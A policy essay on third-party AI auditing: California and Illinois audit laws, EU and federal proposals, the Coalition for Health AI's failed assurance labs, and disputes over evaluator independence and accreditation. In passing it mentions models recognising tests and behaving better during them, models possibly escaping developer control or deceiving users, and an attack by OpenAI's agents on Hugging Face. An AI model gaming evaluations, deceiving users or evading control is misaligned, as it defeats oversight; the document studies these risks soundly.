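The July version of the bill was more ambitious. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a seven-member state commission that would have written two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would have set out what a system had to do to meet California law. An advanced safety standard would have described a system that went well beyond the law and achieved demonstrable results, and IVOs would have judged systems against it.

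Legislators removed the commission and both standards before passing the bill, as the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It said that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. In a separate letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology trade groups wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked comprehensive standards.

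The Chamber was probably right about the commission, but removing it does not address the complaint that audits would lack standards, because the commission would have written them. Meeting both of these objections from business groups is hard.

In place of the commission, the agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, with members that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups should bring in more expertise than seven commissioners would have had, but they also let developers help choose the standards for judging their own products.

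California could therefore designate an IVO in 2028 without having set a safety standard for it to apply. The IVO could adopt a standard from a body such as ISO or write its own. If it wrote its own, its certificates would have much the same basis as the grades that raters already publish, with the added prestige of a state designation.

#### What an audit is worth in court

One early version of SB 813 let a developer defeat a lawsuit over an injury by showing that its model was certified at the time. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

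Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A jury can hear that an auditor approved the developer's controls and still decide that the developer was careless. The clause does not protect an IVO if someone sues it over a wrong assessment.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people. A certificate that could defeat an injured person's claim would have been a good example of that. The final clause is much better for the public, but it removes most of a developer's reason to pay for a voluntary audit.

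### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 is less voluntary, because from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an audit of whether a developer had followed its framework would probably be covered.

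Publishing benchmark scores or public rankings would not require registration, so Epoch AI and Stanford's Transparency Index can carry on as they are. METR's reviews of Anthropic are harder to classify. The law defines an auditor as someone who assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party", and METR could argue that it works on its own behalf.

To register, an auditor supplies a list of the laws it audits under, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and a written procedure that explains its standards and the basis for any claims about accuracy. The law does not require the agency to test these claims before issuing a registration number. Buyers will be able to use the number to identify an auditor and look up its procedures, but it will be of little help in judging the auditor's quality. Designation under SB 813 is much closer to accreditation because the state has to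 judge the applicant.

Registered auditors must have teams with the skills the audit needs, keep their evidence for ten years, and let employees report misconduct. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. But AB 1405 deems licensed accountants to have met its independence requirements if they follow their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates any violation.

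An audit report has to list the gaps in the evidence and anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. This should make it harder for a company to present a narrow audit as a broad one. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the company can keep a bad report private.

Registration could also be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors shared a $5 million bill equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which is a lot for a university laboratory that does one audit. With 500 auditors, each would pay $10,000.

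### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Its audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates wanted an audit requirement in both states' earlier AI safety laws, but it was dropped from both.

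Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A developer with better methods could build an equally capable model below the computing threshold and avoid the audit.

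From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The audit checks whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks and related disclosures. The duty to hire an auditor starts on the same date, so an auditor who begins work early in 2028 will have very little conduct to examine.

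#### Who can do it, and what they can see

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

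The developer also chooses the auditor, and can choose a different one next year. The same arrangement worked badly for Gujarat's pollution regulator. Illinois has no register, licence or random assignment of auditors to offset this, though the attorney general could presumably seek a penalty if a developer hired a plainly unsuitable auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a similar loophole in the White House's agreement with AI companies and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who can do the work. Her question is still a good one for Illinois, where nobody seems to audit the auditors.

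The developer must give its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. But it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't mention a right to test the model or interview staff. An auditor could argue that she needs both to do the audit, but a developer could cite that omission to refuse.

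The restrictions on copying could also make it hard for one audit to serve both states. California requires auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for ten years, while Illinois lets the developer forbid auditors from taking any documents away. The auditor would have to settle this with the developer before starting.

#### What the public gets

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any important departures, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results of the audit, but does not certify the model.

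The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive a redacted copy. METR negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic's redactions mattered, but Illinois doesn't give auditors that right.

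A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A bad audit doesn't stop a developer from releasing its next model.

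### Keeping a promise and being safe

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer did what it promised, which can be very different from whether its models are safe. Suppose one developer's framework promises to hold back any model that scores above 60% on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and its new model scores 55%. A rival set its limit at 30% but released a model that scored 35%. If the two models have the same safeguards, the rival's is less dangerous, but the rival fails its audit and the first developer passes.

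This gives developers a reason to promise little, and they can also change their promises later. If the first developer's next model scored 65%, it could raise its limit to 70%, provided it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. An auditor could report this, but the law doesn't require her to judge whether 70% is a sensible limit.

A 2021 New York City law requires employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but largely lets them decide whether their tools are covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. CDT cites evidence that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

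Illinois avoids part of this problem, because a developer can't easily hide revenue above $500 million. But Illinois still lets the developer decide how strict its own framework should be.

A compliance audit is still useful, because an auditor with the test logs could quickly catch a developer that claimed six weeks of testing but did only four days.

To certify that a model was safe, the auditor would need a limit that applied to every developer and a test that measured the danger properly. Requiring safety certificates by law would not create such a test. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

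### Europe and Congress

The EU relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a convenient way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. These evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of testing models and adequate security.

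The two main exceptions let a developer go without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early enough and couldn't find anyone qualified. Because the developer runs the search, it has some freedom to decide that nobody is good enough. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators. That would make the second exception much harder to claim, because the AI Office could point to its own list. It would also help a university that had the right skills but no reputation among developers.

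The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. They are presumably the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the authorities rather than certifying models.

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee's analysis, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. Developers would have to give the IVO access to their staff and unredacted records. The IVO would check compliance, as in Illinois, but it would also assess whether the developer's framework was adequate, so it could say, for example, that a 60% limit was too high.

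Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, appears to have become law. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027. If Congress passed an equivalent audit requirement, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own.

Anthropic published its own framework for regulation in June 2026. It has no legal force, though Anthropic's later agreement with METR resembles it in several ways. Evaluators would get the unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models. They would publish their own review, stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. This improves on the Illinois arrangement, in which the developer redacts and publishes the auditor's report. Anthropic also suggests licensing evaluators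 and paying them from public or pooled funds.

In an essay the same month, Dario Amodei went further and proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests. Miranda Bogen of CDT, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, is right that outside testing alone won't make these models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026), so developers that do badly must also face consequences.

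### Could this university laboratory qualify?

Suppose a private university in California has an AI safety laboratory with resources worth $2 million a year. A developer provides $600,000 of that as free computing power, which the laboratory uses for its own research. One of the laboratory's professors works for the developer one day a week, designing safety tests. Six of its last 20 doctoral graduates took jobs with the developer. In 2029 the developer offers the laboratory $500,000 to audit whether the developer has followed its own safety framework.

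AB 1405 bars an auditor from accepting an audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a tie.

#### The free computing power

This would probably disqualify the laboratory. If the developer withdrew its gift after a harsh report, the laboratory would lose 30% of its resources. Under SB 813, the agency must also consider whether an IVO depends operationally on the company it assesses, and a laboratory that couldn't run its experiments without the developer is clearly dependent.

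Donated computing power would be less of a concern if the laboratory used it only for the audit. The Next Web reports that METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An evaluator has to run the model somehow, so credits that run out when the investigation ends look more like an audit expense than a gift, and they leave the evaluator with little to protect afterwards.

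The laboratory could solve the problem by buying its research computing elsewhere, if the university can find another $600,000 a year. The law doesn't specify how small a gift must be to be harmless, or how long before an audit it must stop. The law is also a little inconsistent, because the developer could replace the gift with a contract for an annual audit at $500,000. The law would probably allow this if the price was reasonable, but the laboratory would have almost as much to lose.

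#### The part-time professor

The professor can't work on this audit because she designs the company's safety tests. AB 1405 excludes anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with a material part in the subject of the audit. That rule wouldn't apply if her job were unrelated to the audit, such as designing the company's offices, but her current employment would still count as a tie under the general rule.

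A written recusal could well be enough for the laboratory to proceed if she is one of 15 professors and has no say over the audit or its staff. It would probably not be enough if she is the laboratory's director, because her colleagues would be auditing their boss's other employer. The university should also ask whether the developer has given her shares.

#### The graduates

Ties to AI companies through past graduates are the easiest to manage. The law doesn't restrict where an auditor's former students work, and a laboratory good enough to audit an AI company would probably train graduates whom such companies want to hire.

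Current students are more of a problem, because nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company while the audit lasts. A student who sent the developer her CV during the audit would break the law. A student who interned there on safeguards in the summer of 2028 couldn't join an audit of those safeguards until late summer 2029. Doctoral students in AI often do such internships, so the laboratory might have trouble finding enough eligible people.

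A student can apply the day after her part in the audit ends. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months, but legislators dropped the waiting period.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds similar gaps in the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members evaluate AI models. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. California's rules handle recent jobs better, but pending offers only partly better. The specific rule doesn't cover an auditor who receives an unsolicited offer, says nothing and accepts it after signing the report, though the general rule might if someone discovered the offer.

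#### Is the auditor the laboratory or the university?

The law is least clear about whose ties to a developer count. A university laboratory usually isn't a separate legal entity, so the university would probably have to register. The university's ties to the developer might include a donation to the business school, a trustee who sits on the developer's board, or a contract for campus software. California State University, for example, bought ChatGPT for students and staff across its campuses in 2025. Under a strict reading of the law, that purchase might stop any of its laboratories from auditing OpenAI.

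A sensible agency would look mainly at ties that could affect the people doing the audit. The university could help by guaranteeing the laboratory's budget and promising in writing that no dean or fundraiser will see a draft. It could also set up a separate nonprofit for audits, though that wouldn't help much if the same professors ran it and used the same free computers.

The Illinois rule could produce nearly the opposite result. Free computing power isn't obviously a "financial interest" in the laboratory, so Illinois might allow it. But a university whose endowment held any shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, would have a financial interest in Google, because the law makes no exception for small holdings. Read literally, the law could bar most universities with large endowments from auditing Google, even if their investment offices knew nothing about the audit.

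#### Auditing somebody else

As things stand, the laboratory should turn the job down. It could still audit a different developer, since AB 1405 applies its independence test to each audit separately. But if that developer competed with the one supplying the free computers, the competitor might reasonably object that the laboratory had a reason to judge it harshly. That objection could succeed because the rule covers objectivity as well as independence.

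The laboratory might also not be very good at this kind of audit. Checking compliance means sampling records, tracing who approved what and reporting the results to an auditing standard, which accountants do routinely and AI researchers almost never do. But accountants may not notice that a developer ran its safety test badly. A joint team would make sense, with the accounting firm checking the records and the laboratory assessing the science.

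Confidentiality could be another obstacle. Some universities refuse research contracts that limit what their staff can publish, and Illinois lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on their auditors. A professor who spends six months on an audit might be unable to publish a paper about it, so the work would do little for her career.

A university would have more to offer if the law required certifiers to judge whether a developer's limits were strict enough, or whether its tests measured what they were supposed to. Those are research questions, and academics are used to arguing about them in public. The Great American AI Act draft and Anthropic's framework would both pay for that kind of judgement, but neither California nor Illinois requires it.

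## What gives a private certifier the right to judge?

California can register a university as an auditor, and Anthropic can invite METR into its offices, but neither step obliges anyone else to believe the auditor. Whether people should believe an auditor depends on four things, and critics and defenders of AI raters often have different ones in mind.

A driving test has all four. The examiner can recognise bad driving (competence). She isn't related to the candidate, and she earns the same whether he passes or fails (independence). She marks him against a published list of faults and tells him which ones he committed, and he can complain to someone else if she broke the rules (fair procedure). The law also gives her the power to decide whether he may drive alone (authority). A racing driver might judge him better but could not give him a licence. Authority can also come from the consent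 of the people affected, as when two neighbours ask a third to settle a dispute about a fence.

Gujarat's pollution auditors had certified teams and authority from the state, but they lacked independence, and many of their readings were false. METR's permission to inspect Anthropic comes from the company itself rather than a state, and nobody has asked the people a dangerous model would hurt for their consent. Gyges praises METR's professionalism but thinks that about 35 employees are too few to watch a company of thousands.

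Fair procedure is the easiest of the four to provide. Stanford's team already lets companies reply to draft scores, and Epoch AI publicly corrected its mathematics test. Appeals are rarer, and a company that still disagrees with its grade generally has to persuade the same people who gave it. That is tolerable for a ranking that buyers can ignore, but if a certifier could keep a product off the market, the developer should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the first decision.

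### The Coalition for Health AI

Hospitals use AI to read scans and predict which patients will get worse. A tool that works at one hospital can fail at another whose patients are older or poorer, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked the staff to check every tool. In late 2023 leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members included the Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Google and Microsoft, proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to do the checking. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI's chief executive, the physician Brian Anderson, wanted about 30 labs, spread across the country to reflect its different populations.

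The plan made technical sense, because hospitals have the patient records that a realistic test needs and the doctors who can say which errors matter. A later CHAI partnership shows roughly how a laboratory would have worked. The medical schools at Mount Sinai and Morehouse supplied records without patients' identities, and the company BeeKeeper AI ran different vendors' heart-failure algorithms on them in a secure system.

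The plan also had support in government. Two senior health officials joined CHAI's board as nonvoting members, and the head of the FDA said in March 2024 that he supported the coalition's work. But Reader (2024) reported that start-ups and their investors, who had no part in the planning, were already objecting.

#### Judging one's rivals

Many of the organisations behind the laboratories also built or sold AI. The president of Mayo Clinic Platform said in 2024 that Mayo already had a laboratory that tested "commercial algorithms and self-developed algorithms". At a House hearing that May, the Republican Mariannette Miller-Meeks pointed out that Mayo had more than 200 AI deployments and employed some of CHAI's leaders. She said the arrangement "does not pass the smell test". An FDA official replied that CHAI and the agency did not work for each other.

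In July a lobby group, the AI Healthcare Working Group (2024), called the officials' board seats "a clear conflict of interest", and both officials left the board that month. In December Miller-Meeks and three other Republicans asked the health department to withdraw its support for CHAI's model. According to Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, the four objected to fee-based laboratories "comprised of companies that compete" and questioned the department's legal authority to create them.

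The objection is a good one even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose a hospital builds a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and compares it with a start-up's tool on the hospital's own patients. The hospital's tool catches 85% of cases and the start-up's catches 78%, but the result might be reversed at the hospital where the start-up developed its tool. The first hospital could publish accurate numbers and still keep a good competitor out of the market.

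The critics had interests too. One of the loudest was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in health start-ups.

#### The coalition's reply and what happened next

The strongest attack came in October 2025 from Jim O'Neill, the Trump administration's deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the new head of the FDA. In a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, they said the Biden administration had given CHAI the power to regulate start-ups. They promised that no nonprofit would act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator" and refused to fund laboratories that the government could not hold accountable.

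As Anderson said in Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, CHAI never had any power to regulate, and nobody had to use its services. He added that 700 of its 3,000 member organisations were start-ups and that each company had only one seat in a working group. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other founding partners also had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors, so the start-ups' numbers gave them less influence than he suggested. O'Neill said he had heard that start-ups felt they had to join, which is possible even if no law requires membership.

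By then CHAI had dropped the laboratories. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed in early 2025 because hospitals cared more about monitoring the tools they already had than about testing new ones. One rich hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Anderson has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to a political one, but the dates support his account. CHAI was slow to tell people, though, and in June 2025 Anderson was still insisting that "the assurance labs are not dead".

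After the article appeared, Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI, though Anderson says no hospital left. In February 2026 a partner company reported that CHAI had told its partners to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

Older accreditors have taken over some of the work. In August 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, gave its first certificate for responsible use of AI to a New Jersey health system (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). The certificate covers the health system, not the tools it buys. In *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Anderson argues that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, which the laboratories were supposed to supply.

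CHAI was very competent but had very little independence from the industry. Its procedures were also unfinished. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who would pay for the tests and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest, while Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would open by the end of the year. CHAI's limited authority came from the goodwill of one administration, which it lost when the next one took office.

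The independence problem was partly fixable. Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two critiques of AI evaluators, cites a rule that American heart specialists use when writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. Under such a rule, Mayo's doctors could have helped design a sepsis test but could not have decided whether a rival's tool passed.

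Jay Obernolte, one of the four Republicans who signed the December letter, co-wrote the 2026 draft federal law that would license private AI auditors. He evidently doesn't object to private evaluators if Congress authorises them and they don't compete with the applicant.

### The dispute over effective altruism

The 2026 dispute over AI safety evaluators was more about their personal ties and beliefs than about their work. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its supporters concluded years ago that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some went to work for AI developers, and others founded, funded or joined the organisations that now test the developers' models.

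In September, as companies were promising to give evaluators access, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. METR responded that it takes no money from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. Others in the industry told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees are well placed to test models.

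In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found many of the same donors and career paths among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He asks whether people would trust inspectors of BP and Shell with similar ties to the oil industry. His test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less.

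Some of the ties Bak-Coleman found would fail that test. METR disclosed that one evaluator on its November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there at the time. METR could still truthfully answer no on the forum's checklist, which covers only current jobs. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The checklist would also let one developer control the evaluator of another, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares involved. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, although nothing suggests that Anthropic controls it.

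*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the Foundation for Freedom Online, makes a more partisan version of this argument, comparing evaluators to the experts who advised social media companies on false information. Much of it is guilt by association. For example, it criticizes METR's chief executive for having argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether an AI model can write malware. But it also objects that nobody elected the evaluators, which is a fair point about their authority.

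The foundation thinks the evaluators exaggerate the danger to gain power, whereas Gyges suspects them of being too lenient with their friends. METR tends to accept Anthropic's conclusions while criticising its evidence, which doesn't fit either theory very well.

Shared beliefs may do more harm by leading evaluators to overlook the same faults. Suppose three organisations examine a model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they learned the same methods from the same people and would all overlook the same fault, the chance is still 20%, so the second and third examinations do nothing to reduce the risk.

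The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), offers an answer to the charge of groupthink. It asks developers to let in several organisations with different viewpoints and to let them say where they disagree. It also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with a leading developer, and that they get the same access as the developer's senior staff doing comparable work. The signatories include Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on racial bias in face recognition, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe. Developers who want to answer the charge could start by inviting people like them.

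These ties are a good reason not to let any one group of friends be the only certifier. But they don't show that any particular finding was wrong, and they are a weak reason to ignore a report that publishes its evidence.

### Can a campaigner also grade companies?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation and publishes the AI Safety Index. Critics can object that it benefits when companies get bad grades, because those grades help it argue for new laws, and that a good grade would make its fundraising harder.

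The usual reply is that nobody with an interest in AI is neutral. Developers want high grades, and accounting firms want laws that make developers hire accountants. The critics have backers as well. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting much of the hostility to AI safety organisations. On this view, readers should judge a rater by its criteria instead of its motives.

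Open criteria help a lot when readers can recalculate the score. Suppose a campaign group asks 20 yes-or-no questions worth five points each and gives a developer 60. A reader who thinks the question about military contracts is irrelevant can drop it and recalculate. Readers can't do this with the Safety Index, because its reviewers' individual grades are secret. Recalculating also doesn't solve the problem of who picked the questions. A group that opposes downloadable models could ask six questions that every such model will fail, and still mark every answer accurately.

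A campaigner should be free to grade companies. Certification is different because a buyer or a court may rely on the result. If a campaign group wants to certify models, somebody else should choose the criteria, and the group's staff should not lobby for a law that their own verdicts would help to pass.

### Who should have to prove what?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence object even to honest, independent evaluators. They argue that because experts disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone, developers should have to prove that it won't. In their view, evaluators instead let developers carry on until somebody finds a danger, which leaves the public to prove that the danger exists. The campaigners add that evaluators absorb money and talent that could go into passing laws, and that people are reassured when evaluators don't mention extinction.

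The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose outsiders examine ten new models and find strong evidence that one is dangerous and three are safe, but nothing conclusive about the other six. Given the same test results, developers can release nine models if the public has to prove danger, but only three if developers have to prove safety.

The campaigners are right about the present rules. Anthropic could keep selling its model after METR found in May 2026 that the company's safety argument was inadequate. If the law had required Anthropic to prove its claim, METR's finding would have been a reason to refuse approval.

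But the example also shows that evaluators don't have to leave the burden of proof on the public. Anthropic made the argument for safety, and METR looked for flaws in it. A law could attach consequences to that process without changing how METR works. A law requiring proof of safety would be much harder to pass if nobody had practised judging such proof.

Under a 1938 law, American companies could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval. The FDA already had reviewers who knew how to read the evidence. AI evaluators may be preparing for a similar change, though Congress changed drug law only after a disaster.

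The campaigners could reply that we may not get a second chance with AI, and that today's methods can't prove a powerful model safe. If so, requiring proof would amount to a ban. There is a serious argument for a ban, but it would be better for campaigners to make it openly than to blame evaluators for not imposing one.

#### Certifying what nobody understands

Even a narrow, accurate certificate can lead people to think that somebody understands the product, though nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives the answers it does. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions about the science of testing remain open. People may also read more into an evaluator's involvement than the evaluator intended. METR published *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* to explain that its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic was a set of informal pilots.

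Regulators approve things nobody fully understands. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, because long experience showed what doses patients could survive. A certifier can likewise measure how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice without knowing why it does.

Testing works much less well for rare failures. If a model behaves well in 3,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 failures a day across ten million daily conversations. Some AI models can also recognise a test and may behave better during it. It is therefore reasonable to certify a model for common errors, but nobody knows enough to promise that it will never deliberately deceive its users.

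### Who would accredit the certifiers?

A hospital buying software can't investigate every certifier's donors, methods and family ties. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a paper by Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, describes evaluation as a young field that does not yet provide the "trust infrastructure" AI needs. An accreditor could check each certifier's competence, finances and appeals process once for all buyers. It could also withdraw approval from certifiers that went wrong, but it could not make up for a missing safety standard.

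The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, has the technical knowledge to accredit certifiers. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that CAISSI's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. That might make it hard for the centre to approve a certifier the president disliked, or to drop one he favoured.

The AI Evaluator Forum knows the work better than anyone and could accredit its own members. But those members share staff and donors, and they would be approving one another, which is uncomfortably close to what Republicans disliked about CHAI.

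*Misaligned by design*, a paper on AI in Nordic primary care, argues that verification needs no new agency. It would give the work to the national medicines agencies and to the private certifiers that already approve medical devices under EU law, with networks of clinics supplying test cases. These bodies have a legal mandate and don't depend on AI developers. But TÜV Rheinland also had that kind of mandate when it approved the maker of the fraudulent breast implants, and general-purpose models have no equivalent of a medicines agency.

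For those models, the most promising choice is probably a national accreditation body such as Britain's UKAS, with a mandate from the legislature and technical advice from several institutes. It would have experience assessing certifiers, and no developer or evaluator would control it. It could start from the first guidance on good practice by an international network of government institutes, which UK AISI reports the network finished in 2026, partly to support outside evaluators.

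A body that accredits AI certifiers should test them as well as read their policies. Accreditors often require medical laboratories to analyse samples whose contents somebody else already knows. An AI accreditor could train models with hidden faults, mix them with sound ones, and see which certifiers found the faults. Twenty faults would give only a rough measure, because a certifier that found 15 might have a true success rate from about 51% to 91%, but they would be enough to expose a certifier that found three. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Certifiers would also learn what kinds of faults the accreditor tends to plant, so it would have to keep inventing new kinds.
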